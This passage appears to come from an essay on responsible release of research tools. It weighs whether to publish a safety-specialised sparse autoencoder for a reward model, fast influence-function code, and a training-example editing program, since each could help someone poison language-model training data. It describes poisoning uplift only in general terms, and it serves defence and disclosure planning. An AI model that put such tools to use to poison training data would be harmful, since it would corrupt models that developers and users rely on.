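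A second group has trained an SAE on safety preference data for a reward model that many developers download. This release deserves a review because the SAE is specialised for safety, closely fits a particular model, and may have no public equivalent. The reward model is already trained, so newly poisoned data can't affect the copies in use, but it could harm people who train the next version, or similar models, on the same public data.

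Reviewers could measure the uplift by comparing the SAE with the best available methods that don't use it, on a private copy of the data and at the same poisoning budget. They should measure specificity as well as the loss of safety, because specificity was SAFER's larger advantage. If the SAE added little, the group could publish it immediately. If it added a lot, the group should warn the reward model's developer and the maintainers of the datasets, and give them a few months to screen the data and publish checksums.

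During those months, the group could let the developer and the maintainers use the SAE. It could also leave the list of safety features out of the public release, though this would slow but not stop an attacker who had the preference data and a language model to rate the features. Withholding the SAE permanently would be hard to justify, because anyone who had read the SAFER paper and could run the reward model could train a similar SAE, and small developers would lose a way to clean their data.

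The third release is code that computes influence functions faster than existing programs. A poisoner could use it to choose which SFT examples to rewrite, but choosing them this way has so far done only modestly more damage than choosing them at random. She would also need the training data, a suitable model and enough computing power. A developer who wants to trace bad behaviour to its source needs the same program, and usually has better access to the model and the data. The authors should publish the code with an impact statement.

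Researchers releasing a tool that traces a model's behaviour to its training data should treat the release differently if it also includes a program that calculates how to edit training examples, as Infusion does. Tracing a behaviour doesn't require that program, so they could leave it out and most defenders would lose little. There is not much reason to do so at present, because Rosser and colleagues have already published theirs and its effect on language models is tiny. If a later version could change the behaviour of a finished assistant, its developers should have it reviewed before they release it.
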